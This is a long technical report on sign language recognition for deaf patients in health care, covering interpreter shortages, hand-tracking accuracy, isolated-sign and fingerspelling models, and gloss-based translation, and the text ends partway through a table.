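# Hand-Gesture and Sign Language Recognition for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing People in Health Care: Accuracy, Deployment and Safety

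## Deaf patients, sign languages and the recognition task

Sign language recognition means automatically identifying a person's signs from video or sensor data. Sign language translation, which is harder, turns continuous signing into sentences of a spoken or written language. Engineers have worked on both for decades, and some have built systems for hospitals and clinics, where a deaf patient and a hearing doctor often share no language.

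A sign language is a natural language with its own vocabulary and grammar. It has no standard written form and does not follow the spoken language around it. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) are different languages, although most hearing people in the United States and Britain speak English. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions* gives the number of national sign languages as more than 200, about 40% of them legally recognized, while the United Nations gives a figure of more than 300. There is no official count of signers either, but the Federation estimates that more than 70 million people belong to signing communities.

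Signers convey meaning through the shape, location and movement of their hands. At the same time, the face, head and torso add grammar and meaning of their own, which linguists call non-manual markers. In ASL, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a headshake can negate a sentence. Positions in the space in front of the body also carry meaning. A patient giving a family history may place her mother on the left and her father on the right, then point left to show that her mother had the stroke. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026), which introduced a translation model for phones, explains that a machine reading signing has to follow fine movements of the whole upper body and then translate, whereas speech dictation maps sounds to words of the same language.

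### Who would use it

Lower-case "deaf" describes hearing status, while capitalised "Deaf" describes the signing community and its organisations. The distinction matters here because most people with hearing loss do not sign. *Still ignored* (2025), a survey report by the British charities RNID and SignHealth, says that more than 15 million adults in England are deaf or have hearing loss. It puts the number of deaf BSL users at an estimated 73,000, or about one in 200 of that group.

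American figures are less precise. Sanchez (2025), in *Overcoming Communication Barriers to Improve Patient Safety for American Sign Language Users*, reports that about 11 million Americans are deaf or hard of hearing, of whom about a million adults use ASL; other researchers put the number of Deaf signers at half that. The figures vary partly because the census does not ask whether people use ASL at home as their primary language, as Johnson, Smetana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do's and Don'ts of Taking Care of Deaf Patients*.

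According to *Emergency department patient‐centred care perspectives from deaf and hard‐of‐hearing patients*, hard-of-hearing people who rely on speech typically lost their hearing later in life, after learning a spoken language. They can tell the doctor what is wrong but have trouble following the answer. Captions help with that, as does a clinician who faces them and speaks clearly, but a system that recognizes signs offers them almost no benefit.

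Recognition could translate what signers say to a doctor, but conveying the doctor's reply is a separate problem. Some deaf people, many of them signers, read the written language with difficulty and may not understand a correct English sentence on a screen. McKee, Plegue and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of health literacy among Deaf American Sign Language users*, tested 408 Deaf signers and 445 hearing people in three American cities. The Deaf group read English at an average school grade of 7.7, compared with 9.4 for the hearing group. Reading levels varied widely within the Deaf group. A participant one standard deviation below the average read at about fourth-grade level, while many others read well.

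The same researchers measured health literacy with six questions about a nutrition label, given in ASL to the Deaf group. Deaf participants had 3.7 times the odds of an inadequate score, even though the two groups did equally well on a non-verbal reasoning test. McKee and colleagues attributed much of the gap to missed language. Many deaf children lack full access to any language in their first years, and later they miss the dinner-table conversations where hearing children learn things such as which illnesses run in the family.

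### Four tasks, one sentence

Suppose a nurse asks a deaf patient about drug allergies before an injection, and the patient wants to answer "I am not allergic to penicillin". In ASL, the patient might fingerspell "penicillin" with raised eyebrows to mark it as the topic. She might then point to herself and sign "allergy" while shaking her head, which can express "not" without a separate hand sign.

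Researchers divide the problem of reading such an answer into four tasks. The outputs below show what each kind of system would produce if it made no mistakes. Words in capitals are glosses, the written labels that researchers give to signs.

| Task | What the system receives | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerspelling recognition | The spelled drug name | P-E-N-I-C-I-L-L-I-N |
| Isolated sign recognition | A short clip of one sign | ALLERGY |
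| Continuous recognition | The whole answer | PENICILLIN ME ALLERGY, with NOT if the system also reads the headshake |
| Translation | The whole answer | "I am not allergic to penicillin." |

Fingerspelling recognition has the smallest set of possible answers, the letters of the alphabet, but it is difficult because fluent spellers sign quickly and run the handshapes together. One wrong letter can also produce a different real word. For example, Google DeepMind reported that its own model produced "grey" when the signer had spelled "prey".

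An isolated sign recogniser picks the best match from a fixed vocabulary. If the patient makes a sign outside it, a simple recogniser still returns the nearest sign in the vocabulary. The patient also has to sign one word at a time, which nobody does in conversation. Most medical research has nevertheless focused on this task. Marcolino and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication*, reviewed 23 recognition systems for health care, and at least 18 of them handled only isolated words.

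In continuous recognition, the signer does not have to pause between signs, so the system must work out where each sign ends and the next begins while the hands keep moving. Its output keeps the signs in order but may omit anything the hands did not express. This is the dangerous case for the nurse, because a system that tracks only hands would miss the patient's non-manual negation and output PENICILLIN ME ALLERGY, the opposite of what the patient said.

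Translation has to turn the headshake into "not", put the words into English order and add "am" and "to", which have no counterpart in the signing. Many systems use glosses as an intermediate step. Google DeepMind's model skips them on the grounds that they fail to capture non-manual markers and the use of space. The order of difficulty is only rough, because a system that translates whole sentences fluently can still misread a quickly fingerspelled name, which in medicine may be the name of a drug.

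### How a medical visit works now

In a well-arranged appointment, the clinic knows in advance that the patient signs and books a qualified interpreter. The interpreter sits where the patient can see both interpreter and clinician, and interprets everything that either of them says or signs. In *What are Deaf sign language users' experiences as patients in healthcare services?*, a review of 51 papers, Rogers, Lovell and colleagues (2025) report that patients with this arrangement said they could ask questions, felt fully informed and trusted the clinician more.

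Some hospitals provide an interpreter by video instead of in person, though patients complain of frozen screens. Without any interpreter, patients and staff rely on lip-reading, written notes or a relative. A lip-reader may catch only part of what the clinician says, and the usefulness of notes depends on how well the patient reads. *Locked out* (Atkinson, 2025), a report for the UK government's BSL Advisory Board, describes a deaf man with motor neurone disease who was ready for the operating theatre when staff realised there was no interpreter. They went through consent, anaesthetics and allergy checks with pen and paper. His spouse said he could not read what they wrote.

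Relatives very often stand in for professional interpreters. In the RNID and SignHealth survey, 54% of the 1,114 respondents in England had relied on a partner, relative or friend to interpret or relay information at least some of the time, and 15% had relied on their own children. Staff cannot check what a relative passes on. A South African physiotherapist interviewed for *Perceptions of physiotherapists regarding challenges experienced by patients with Deafness* (2025) said, "we don't know if they pass exact information to these patients."

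In the same English survey, about one in five people needed a communication professional at appointments, such as an interpreter, lipspeaker or note-taker. Of these, 7% said they always got one and 36% said they never did. Among signers, 80% had been to an appointment where the promised professional did not appear. The survey included only 121 signers, and because anyone could answer it online, people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Cregor (2026), in *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*, reports a smaller, more recent count, in which an interpreter was present at 21% of the 205 NHS appointments that the charity supported between January and August 2026. The charity often steps in because no interpreter has come, so this figure probably overstates the national problem.

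*Diabetes Care Disparities in Deaf/Hard of Hearing and Blind/Low Vision Populations* (2024) cites research in which US health services failed to provide ASL interpreters half the time. Both countries legally require hospitals to arrange effective communication, but regulators still have to intervene. For example, the US HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) intervened with a Pennsylvania hospital over a deaf emergency patient.

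This is partly because there are too few interpreters. The BSL Advisory Board's *Executive summary* (2025) gives figures of 87,000 deaf BSL users in the UK and just over 1,600 registered communication professionals, or about 54 users for each professional. The register also covers lipspeakers, note-takers and speech-to-text reporters, so the number of users per interpreter is higher. In the United States, the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, gives a national estimate of roughly 50 ASL users per interpreter. Interpreters are also unevenly spread. The reporter Michael Achterling found 15 nationally certified interpreters in North Dakota, none in the western part of the state.

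Bookings can fail even where interpreters exist. According to RNID and SignHealth, NHS services mostly buy interpreting from agencies whose contracts commonly ask for two weeks' notice, and the agencies handle requests at shorter notice on a "best efforts" basis. Staff mistake a request for a confirmed booking. BSL is typically about 2% of an agency's business, so an agency could leave every BSL appointment unfilled and still meet its targets. In Ontario, Deaf patients told researchers that hospitals had refused to book interpreters because of the cost, according to *Combating Medical Violence Against Deaf, DeafBlind, Blind and Partially Sighted Communities* (2026).

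One English hospital trust, North Cheshire and Mersey, improved interpreter support for deaf patients a good deal without new sign-recognition technology. It put alerts on patient records, trained staff and tracked whether interpreters came. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Spotlight on accessible communication* shows the share of deaf patients who reported appropriate interpreter support rising from 5% to 87%. Interpreter use rose by only half in one year, which is hard to reconcile with so large an increase, and some of the increase may come from who answered or what they were asked. Still, a hospital considering recognition software because "there are no interpreters" would benefit from checking its booking system first.

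Human interpreters also make errors, and any fair test of a machine has to allow for them. According to the diabetes paper, interpreters are uncomfortable with medical content about a third of the time. *Communication barriers for d/Deaf people with cancer* (2026) quotes a patient whose doctor had spoken of "high risks". The interpreter in effect signed a warning that the patient could die, and the patient said that an accurate interpretation would have led to different decisions.

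### What poor communication does to patients

The most direct evidence concerns patients' understanding of their care. In the RNID and SignHealth survey, about half of the 81 signers whose communication needs had gone unmet reported that they had not understood their diagnosis or how to take their medication. The *Locked out* report repeats this as a finding about BSL users in general, but the question covered only those 81. The review by Rogers and colleagues found the same confusion in several countries. Some patients did not know how often to use an inhaler, and others did not know they needed to keep taking a medicine long-term. Most of the 51 papers reviewed were interview or focus-group studies, which can show how a misunderstanding comes about but not how common it is.

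The consequences can include wrong treatment and misdiagnosis. *Ombudsman warns public services' communications are falling short for people with disabilities* (2026) describes a Deaf woman who went to her GP surgery for a flu vaccination, found no interpreter and received the wrong vaccine. Psychiatric Times' *The Importance of Improving Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Competency in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) warns that clinicians who do not allow for the effects of early language deprivation can mistake them for psychosis.

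Deaf Australia (2025) called the death of a 92-year-old Deaf man in a Sydney hospital preventable. The hospital's own review, as the organisation reports it, confirmed the narrower point that he had no interpreter at critical stages of his care. The Ombudsman's *Teenager had to tell his Deaf mother that her father might die* concerns a man who saw professional interpreters on three occasions in 11 weeks in hospital. Staff used his grandchildren, aged 16 and 12, to relay medical information. The investigators found serious distress to the family but no effect on his treatment.

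Deaf signers also have worse health on several measures, though the evidence is patchy. *Health outcomes in Deaf signing populations* (Rogers, Rowlandson and colleagues, 2024) covers 35 studies. In a British study, 37% of Deaf participants had raised blood pressure, compared with 21% of the general population. A French study of 80 Deaf cancer patients found more advanced disease at diagnosis for prostate and colorectal cancer, but no significant difference for breast cancer. In a large American sample, 24.9% of Deaf adults reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, compared with 21.7% of hearing adults.

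Not every result showed worse health among deaf people. Deaf people aged 65 to 82 in the British study reported much less cardiovascular disease than the general population, 11.1% against 26.2%. They may have had less disease, or they may have been undiagnosed or never understood their diagnosis; these possibilities cannot be distinguished from self-reports. Of the 35 studies, 29 relied on self-reports, and none met every criterion on the reviewers' quality checklist. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested a weight-loss programme, so the review cannot be used to estimate how much of the health gap better interpreting would close.

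## Capturing the hands, face and body

A system that recognizes signing must first turn the patient's movements into numbers. Some systems pass video pixels directly to the recognition model. Others first reduce each frame to landmarks, the estimated coordinates of body points such as fingertips and shoulders. Estimating the landmarks of a hand is called hand-pose estimation. Of the 15 camera-based systems covered in *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication*, 10 used one of two ready-made trackers, MediaPipe or OpenPose.

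Capture errors carry over into the later stages. If the tracker records a straight finger as bent, the recogniser receives a handshape the patient never made.

### From a video frame to landmarks

Google's free MediaPipe software is the usual choice for sign language work. *MediaPipe Hands* (Zhang, Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes its hand tracker, which uses two models in turn. The first searches the whole frame for palms, which are easier to find than whole hands because a palm or fist keeps roughly the same shape while the fingers move. The software then crops the picture to a box around the hand, rotated to match the hand's angle.

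The second model works only on this crop. It predicts 21 landmarks, one at the wrist and four on each finger, including the thumb. Each landmark has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a depth relative to the wrist. The model also estimates the probability that the crop contains a hand, and whether it is a left or right hand.

Google's engineers trained the landmark model on about 16,000 photographs marked with the correct points and 100,000 computer-generated images of a hand. The model learned depth only from the generated images, and depth remains its weakest output.

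For the next frame, the software usually skips the palm search. It places the crop where the previous landmarks were and searches again only if the probability that a hand is present falls below a threshold. This saves a lot of computing but relies on the hand staying close to where it was. Grishchenko and Bazarevsky (2020) acknowledge in *MediaPipe Holistic* that the tracker can lose its target during fast movement and then has to find it again.

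MediaPipe Holistic tracks the face and body as well as the hands. It first estimates the body's position from a 256-by-256-pixel copy of the frame, which is too coarse to read the fingers. The body points show roughly where the hands and face are, so the software crops those areas from the full-resolution frame. Small additional models then correct the crops. In Google's test, this correction cut the average hand error from 11.8% to 9.7% of the hand's size. Arm positions also help the software tell the left hand from the right.

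Google's *Holistic Landmarker* guide gives the current total as 553 landmarks: 478 on the face, 33 on the body and 21 on each hand. In the penicillin example, the hand landmarks would capture the sign for "allergy", and the face and body landmarks would capture the headshake that negates it.

### Removing the effect of distance

Raw coordinates depend on where the patient sits. The same sign covers more of the picture when the camera is close, and a recogniser could mistake that difference for a difference in signing. Developers therefore normalise the landmarks. They subtract a centre point from every coordinate and divide by the distance between the shoulders:

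x′ = (x − cₓ) / d  and  y′ = (y − c_y) / d

Here (cₓ, c_y) is the centre, for example the midpoint between the shoulders, and d is the distance between them. The table applies this to invented pixel coordinates for a patient holding one hand in front of her chest. Vertical coordinates increase downwards from the top of the picture.

| | Near the camera | Twice as far away |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulders | (400, 300) and (800, 300) | (540, 360) and (740, 360) |
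| Centre | (600, 300) | (640, 360) |
| Shoulder distance | 400 | 200 |
| Wrist | (700, 500) | (690, 460) |
| Normalised wrist | (100/400, 200/400) = (0.25, 0.5) | (50/200, 100/200) = (0.25, 0.5) |

The wrist has the same normalised position both times, a quarter of a shoulder width to one side and half a shoulder width down. However, normalisation cannot restore the detail lost at twice the distance, where the hand covers only a quarter as many pixels.

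The method also assumes that the patient faces the camera. If the more distant patient turned 60 degrees, her shoulders would appear 100 pixels apart instead of 200. A wrist 100 pixels below them would have a normalised height of 1.0 instead of 0.5, as if the hand were near her waist. An error of that size matters because the location of a sign carries part of its meaning.

Developers often discard most of the landmarks a tracker produces. In *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models*, Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024) used a recogniser that normalised by shoulder distance and kept only 27 points for the whole signer. A recogniser may therefore receive very little facial information even when the tracker follows the face in detail.

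### How accurate current trackers are

*VERA-Hand* (Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi, 2026) tested six trackers on videos of 13 people making gestures to control a screen, using manually corrected landmarks for 10,690 hands. No tracker came first on every measure. MediaPipe Hands placed its points most precisely, but only 57% of them fell within a tenth of the wrist-to-middle-knuckle distance of the corrected positions, or about a centimetre on an adult hand. That score excludes about 3,400 hands that MediaPipe Holistic had placed almost perfectly, because the researchers had used Holistic to draft the landmarks. The remaining hands were probably harder than average.

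MediaPipe Hands also confused left and right for 4.4% of the hands it found, compared with 0.5% for Holistic, which can use the position of the arms. Sapiens2, a newer and much larger tracker, almost never confused left and right, but in 85% of frames it placed a second, false hand on top of the real one. A simple filter that kept only the detection with the higher confidence score when two hands overlapped removed nearly all of these duplicates.

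Fingerspelling needs only one hand, so the presence of a second can affect recognition. The recogniser in *OpenFS* (2026) was much more robust to inaccurate landmarks when it first identified the signing hand and ignored the other.

*Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) tested eight trackers on sign language. In 20 videos of German weather forecasts, MediaPipe lost the left hand in 20% of the frames that contained signing and the right hand in 24%, while OpenPose lost the left hand in 8% and the right in 4%. When MediaPipe lost a hand, all the hand's points disappeared together, and the translation model received zeros in their place.

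The researchers then trained the same translation model on each tracker's landmarks. They scored the output with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. The model scored 10.3 with MediaPipe's landmarks, 11.7 with those from a tracker called SDPose, and 11.5 with those from the first version of Sapiens. All three scores are low, and the differences are small. The videos were low-resolution, so MediaPipe might lose track of fewer hands with a modern phone camera.

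The ranking changed for single signs. In *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026), MediaPipe clearly outperformed SDPose and a third tracker, AlphaPose, when the recogniser used a reduced set of points. Developers therefore have to test trackers on the task the clinic needs. Speed also matters. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, Sapiens took more than 20 times as long per frame as MediaPipe on an ordinary processor.

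### Video, landmarks, depth cameras and gloves

| Input | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Everything the camera can see, including the face, clothing and room | Direct measurement of depth; anything out of sight |
| Landmarks | Positions of chosen points on the hands, face and body | Detail between the points, and any point the tracker misplaces |
| Depth camera | Distance to visible surfaces, or hand positions in three dimensions | Hidden fingers; with hand-only devices, the face and body |
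| Sensor glove | Bending of the fingers and, with motion sensors, movement of the hand | The face, mouth, head and torso |

Landmarks take up far less data than video and leave out the image of the patient's face, though this only partly hides the patient's identity. They also seem to lose some useful information. Atwell and colleagues tested models on a vocabulary of 2,731 ASL signs and found that one using raw video ranked the correct sign first for 63% of clips, compared with 59% for one using landmarks. The two models differed in design as well as input, so the landmarks may not explain the whole gap. O'Brien and colleagues report that video systems still outperform landmark systems in translation as well.

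Depth cameras measure depth, which MediaPipe has to estimate from ordinary video. In *Evaluation of Commercial Camera-Based Solutions for Tracking Hand Kinematics*, Sprague, Vogel and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 adults bending their fingers in front of a webcam running MediaPipe and a Leap Motion Controller 2, which tracks hands with two infrared cameras. They compared the joint angles with those from an 11-camera laboratory system. The average error was 14.8 degrees for the Leap Motion and 22.5 degrees for MediaPipe. Faster movement made MediaPipe less accurate but had little effect on the Leap Motion. At the middle joint of the ring finger, MediaPipe's average error exceeded 40 degrees, enough to make a straight finger look clearly bent. When the participants spread their fingers instead of bending them, the two systems were about equally accurate.

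Using several webcams can make MediaPipe more accurate than Leap Motion. In *Optimisation and Comparison of Markerless and Marker-Based Motion Capture Methods*, Maggioni, Azevedo-Coste and colleagues (2025) surrounded the hand with four webcams and combined their MediaPipe landmarks. The average error was 10.9 degrees, against 14.7 degrees for three older-model Leap Motion devices. The software triangulated depth from the multiple views instead of relying on MediaPipe's own depth estimate, which had often produced impossible hand poses. Four calibrated cameras around one hand are practical in a laboratory, but a clinic would struggle to fit them around a patient who is also talking to a doctor.

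Gloves measure finger angles even more accurately. Sprague and colleagues cite typical errors below 10 degrees for a glove calibrated to its wearer, and about 5 to 10 degrees more without individual calibration. Because the sensors are on the hand, darkness and crossed fingers should not affect them the way they affect a camera.

However, the sensors cannot detect a raised eyebrow or a headshake, so even a perfect glove would miss the "not" in the allergy answer. A developer would have to add a camera to capture it, which removes much of the reason for using a glove. The health-care review reports accuracy of 72% to 92% for three glove systems, but this is weak evidence of how accurate gloves are, because the review's equipment list shows cameras or camera-equipped glasses for two of the three.

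Many Deaf people reject gloves, partly because the devices treat signing as hand movement alone. *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication* cites complaints that the gloves are bulky and that their cables and circuit boards restrict the hands, but says smaller wireless sensors should help. Another objection, on principle, is that the deaf person has to wear equipment so that hearing people can understand her, while the glove does nothing to help her understand them.

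### What makes tracking fail

Hands that cross or touch hide parts of each other from the camera. O'Brien and colleagues checked 15 signs in which one hand or arm covered the other. Sapiens tracked all 15 acceptably, MediaPipe 11 and SDPose 7. MediaPipe tended to drop a hand, while SDPose always reported two hands but sometimes bent the fingers backwards. The exact ranking means little with only 15 hand-picked signs, but the problem is well known. Meta, which makes headsets that track hands, advises app designers to minimize hand overlap, but signers cannot avoid it because many signs require the hands to touch or cross.

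Motion blur also makes hand tracking less accurate. In Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi's test, MediaPipe Hands scored 0.94 for finding sharp hands and 0.81 for blurred ones, on a scale where 1 means no missed hands and no false ones. On a stricter score that also required reasonably accurate points on the hand, it fell from 0.49 to 0.27. Fast fingerspelling is especially vulnerable to blur. In one 12-frame clip in *OpenFS*, the tracker found the spelling hand only in the last four frames, after the blur had cleared. The recogniser failed to identify which hand was spelling, the only failure of that kind in the test set.

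More advanced software can fill in some of the missing detail by using knowledge of how hands bend. *DexAvatar* (2025), which reconstructs signers in three dimensions, shows examples of realistic fingers recovered from blurred frames. This approach can still fail, as in one of the paper's comparisons, where an older method produced a hand that was anatomically possible but did not match the picture. Such an error could be harder to notice than an impossible hand.

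The evidence on light is less exact. According to Google's 2021 model card for its body tracker, poor light, image noise and movement make the landmarks less accurate and more jittery, but the card does not quantify the effect. Atwell and colleagues found that recognition became less accurate as image quality fell, without separating light from other causes. Accuracy also varied with the signer's apparent skin tone.

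Bazarevsky and Zhang (2019), in *On-Device, Real-Time Hand Tracking with MediaPipe*, note that hands lack the high-contrast patterns that would make them easy to detect. A hand in front of a sleeve or gown of similar colour should be even harder to detect, but none of the tests described here measured this.

Hands are hard to track from the side because the fingers line up behind one another. According to Maggioni and colleagues, a single Leap Motion cannot track a hand turned on its side. An ordinary camera has to rely on estimated depth, which is poor for both the body and the hands. *Physics Informed Human Posture Estimation Based on 3D Landmarks from Monocular RGB-Videos* (2025) left out one of the depth coordinates from Google's body tracker because its scale was inconsistent. Any estimate of how much a side view reduces the accuracy of sign recognition is again an inference.

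### At a hospital bed

The people in these tests were healthy volunteers, interpreters or signers recorded outside hospital, so the effects in the middle column below are inferred. The last column gives the reason for each inference.

| At the bedside | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drip, tape or finger clip | The tracker misplaces points or loses the hand | Measurement studies: Sprague and colleagues noticed that larger markers on the hand seemed to disturb tracking, and Maggioni and colleagues limited the number of markers for a similar reason |
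| Splint or bandage | The fingers cannot form the usual handshape | Reasoning only; Sprague and colleagues' volunteers wore wrist splints, but nobody compared results without them |
| Surgical mask | The camera cannot see mouth movements | Reasoning only |
| Medical gloves | The hand's colour and outline change | Reasoning only |
| Patient lying down | From the side, one arm hides the other; a blanket covers the hips | Measured problems with hidden hands; Google's body tracker centres its picture on the hips |
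| Nurse leaning across | The tracker follows the wrong person or loses a hand | Google's body tracker follows only one person at a time |
| Dim light at night | More blur and jitter | Measured effect of blur; Google's warning about poor light |

Some of these problems would remain even with a perfect tracker. A patient with a drip in one hand may make a two-handed sign with the other hand alone. Another person could probably understand her from context, but a recogniser trained on the two-handed form may output a different sign. Pain, weakness and tremor could also alter signing. Both finger-angle studies recruited only people without hand impairments, so errors may be larger for patients than these studies reported.

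A system can detect some capture failures and ask the patient to repeat the sign. Google's body tracker gives each point two scores, one for being in the picture and one for being both in the picture and unobstructed. MediaPipe Hands gives a single presence score for the whole hand, so software can detect when the hand disappears. When one finger is hidden behind another, the tracker still returns coordinates for it, with no separate warning that they may be wrong. An error in one finger can change a letter in a fingerspelled drug name.

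## Turning movement into words and sentences

Google's researchers often keep 85 of MediaPipe's landmarks, each with three coordinates. At 30 frames a second, one second of signing becomes 7,650 numbers, which a model has to turn into perhaps two words. Developers train a neural network to do this rather than writing rules by hand. They give it many recorded examples with the correct answers and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make those answers more probable. The network's design depends on whether it has to name one sign, transcribe a fingerspelled word or write a sentence.

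### Naming a single sign

An isolated-sign classifier takes a short clip and gives a probability to every sign in its vocabulary. Researchers often measure new classifiers against two older designs, I3D for raw video and ST-GCN for landmarks. Atwell and colleagues compared these two models on 2,731 ASL signs.

I3D is a convolutional network. A convolutional network for photographs slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds strongly where a certain pattern appears, such as an edge at a particular angle. I3D's filters also extend through time. A typical one covers three pixels by three pixels by three frames, so it can respond to a moving edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger and longer patterns, such as a fist opening near the face.

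I3D stands for "inflated 3D". Developers take filters from a network already trained on photographs, repeat them along the time axis and divide their weights by the number of repeats. A motionless clip then produces the same responses as a single photograph, so the network does not have to learn edges and shapes from scratch.

ST-GCN, a spatial-temporal graph convolutional network, starts from landmarks. It links each landmark to its neighbours on the skeleton and to the same landmark in the frames before and after. At every layer, the network recalculates the description of each point from its own features and those of its neighbours:

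hᵢ′ = f( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W hⱼ )

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers describing point j, and the sum runs over point i and its neighbours. The weight aᵢⱼ sets the strength of each link, W is a matrix learned in training, and f is a simple non-linear function. A further step combines each point's features across several frames. A fingertip is four links from the wrist, so its information needs four layers to reach the wrist if the graph has no shortcuts. The network does not have to learn which points belong to the same finger, because the graph already contains those links.

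Both networks end in the same way. The last layer gives each sign k a score zₖ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an invented example with three signs, a model scores ALLERGY 2.0, OPPOSITE 1.0 and PAIN 0.1. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability of the correct sign.

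The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, which might come from a clip that resembles none of the three signs, also give ALLERGY 66%. Because the probability only compares a sign with the others in the vocabulary, it can be high even when the patient made a sign outside it.

Classifiers are much more accurate when they have fewer signs to choose from. *FSboard* (Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) describes PopSign, a phone game that helps hearing parents of deaf children practise ASL. Its recogniser exceeds 99% accuracy because it distinguishes only five signs at a time. For the 2,731-sign vocabulary, the paper cites a system that ranked the correct sign first for 62% of clips and among its first ten guesses for 90%. That is good enough for a video dictionary, where the user picks from a list. A clinic could also limit the choices,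 for example by asking for a number from 0 to 10, but the patient would have to keep to the permitted answers.

### Transcribing fingerspelling

Many fingerspelling systems classify one picture at a time. *Real-Time American Sign Language Interpretation Using Deep Learning and Keypoint Tracking* (Alsharif, Alalwany and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Florida Atlantic University. MediaPipe tracks the hand, and the object detector YOLOv11 draws a box around the hand and labels it as one of 26 letters. The researchers had 130,000 images, 5,000 for each letter. They used 80% for training and split the rest between validation and testing.

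The system's mean average precision was 98.2%. This measure combines how many hands the system finds with how often it gives them the right letter, and it counts a detection only if the box it draws around the hand is in roughly the right place. Galoustian (2025) calls this 98.2% accuracy in the university's news story, *Engineers Bring Sign Language to 'Life' Using AI*, but it does not mean that 98.2% of spelled names come out right.

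There are several reasons for caution. The paper does not state how many people posed for the images, or whether the same people appear in both the training and test sets. MediaPipe also produced the hand-position labels, so it could not have labelled images in which it detected no hand. The researchers turned some images upside down to add variety. In ASL, P is essentially K pointing downwards, so an inverted K may look like P but still be labelled K.

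A still picture cannot show movement, but signers draw J and Z in the air and bounce or slide a handshape to repeat a letter. If a classifier returns L for ten frames in a row, its output doesn't show whether "penicillin" has one L or two. Georg and colleagues point out that such systems really classify handshapes. The systems don't account for how neighbouring letters alter each other at speed, and they don't find where one word ends.

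The speed of fingerspelling makes this worse. Signers in the FSboard recordings spelled common phrases at around 65 words a minute, and some sustained more than 100. At five characters to a word, 65 words a minute leaves about 0.18 seconds per letter. The Florida system took about 73 milliseconds per frame on a laptop, so it would process only two or three frames per letter, and some of those would show the hand between two shapes.

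FSboard is a dataset for transcribing fingerspelling at this natural speed. Georg and colleagues recruited 147 Deaf signers through a Deaf-led media organisation and lent them phones. The signers recorded 266 hours of one-handed spelling, about 3.2 million characters, in various places and from various angles. The test set has 15 signers and a set of phrases that do not appear in the training data.

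The researchers then further trained ByT5, a Google language model already trained on large amounts of text, which writes one character at a time. A simple layer converts the landmarks in each frame into the kind of vector that ByT5 normally receives for a character of text. The model generates each character from all the frames and the characters it has already written, so it does not need the start time of each letter.

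They measured the result with the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the length of the correct text. Writing "penicilin" for "penicillin" is one deletion in ten characters, an error rate of 10%. The model's error rate was 11.1%, and it transcribed 52.9% of phrases perfectly.

The average phrase in the dataset has about 21 characters. If errors were spread evenly, only about 8% of such phrases would be perfect. The much higher figure shows that errors cluster in some phrases and leave many others entirely correct. In the published examples, the model transcribed a ten-digit phone number correctly but turned "newark new jersey" into "newton jussey". It also wrote "elbert" for "hubert", which a receptionist would have no reason to question.

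ByT5's pretraining on written text accounts for much of the accuracy. When the researchers trained the same network without it, the error rate rose to 33.8%. But pretraining can also make the model replace an unclear spelling with a more familiar form, which may be why "sparks nv", a city and state, became "sparks.net". Other errors come from ambiguous handshapes. The letters V and W use the same handshapes as the numbers 2 and 6, and the model read "vw" in a web address as "26". A dose spelled out after a drug name could cause similar confusion.

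The face helps a little, even though signers spell with the hand alone. Removing the face landmarks raised the error rate to 12.0%, probably because many signers mouth the word. Halving the frame rate to 15 a second raised the error rate only to 11.8%, but at about four frames a second it reached 27.1%.

The recordings differ from medical conversation in two ways. First, the phrases are stock sentences, web addresses, street addresses, phone numbers and people's names, with no category for drugs, so the results do not show how often the model would confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. Second, the participants were spelling for a phone, outside any conversation. Signers spell faster and less clearly when the context makes the word easy to guess, for example when a patient mentions the same drug again. Georg and colleagues cite character error rates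 of 13.9% and 17.3% for people reading spelled words cut out of longer videos.

A British clinic could not simply use the same model, because BSL has a two-handed alphabet.

### Translation through glosses

Signed sentences do not follow English word order, although fingerspelled words keep their English spelling. Many early translation systems handled this with glosses, which are written labels for signs. One part of the system recognized the signs and labeled them in the order the patient made them, and another turned the glosses into an English sentence.

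Training recordings come with a list of glosses but usually don't mark when each sign begins and ends. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) allows training on them anyway. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every gloss and to a "blank", which means that no new sign should be written. CTC then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks.

Suppose a clip has only three frames and the correct glosses are ME ALLERGY. Writing a blank as a dash, five sequences produce that result:

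- ME, ME, ALLERGY
- ME, ALLERGY, ALLERGY
- –, ME, ALLERGY
- ME, –, ALLERGY
- ME, ALLERGY, –

The probability of each sequence is the product of its three frame probabilities. CTC adds up all the sequences that produce the correct glosses:

P(glosses | video) = Σ over valid sequences of p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Training raises this total, and the network learns the timing as a by-product. If the patient makes the same sign twice in a row, a blank has to separate the two, or CTC would merge them. CTC also requires the output to follow the order of the signs. Glosses keep that order but English often does not, so a separate text generator has to handle the reordering.

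Errors in the glosses can carry over into the sentence. *SignFLIP* (An, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports gloss error rates of 28.8% for its own model and 27.4% for the best comparison system on CSL-Daily, a set of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language.

Even perfect glosses leave out part of a signer's meaning. The table shows what is lost when a patient signs "If I climb stairs, I get a bad pain in my chest" and the system writes CLIMB-STAIRS ME HURT.

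| What the patient does | What it means | What the gloss keeps |
|---|---|---|
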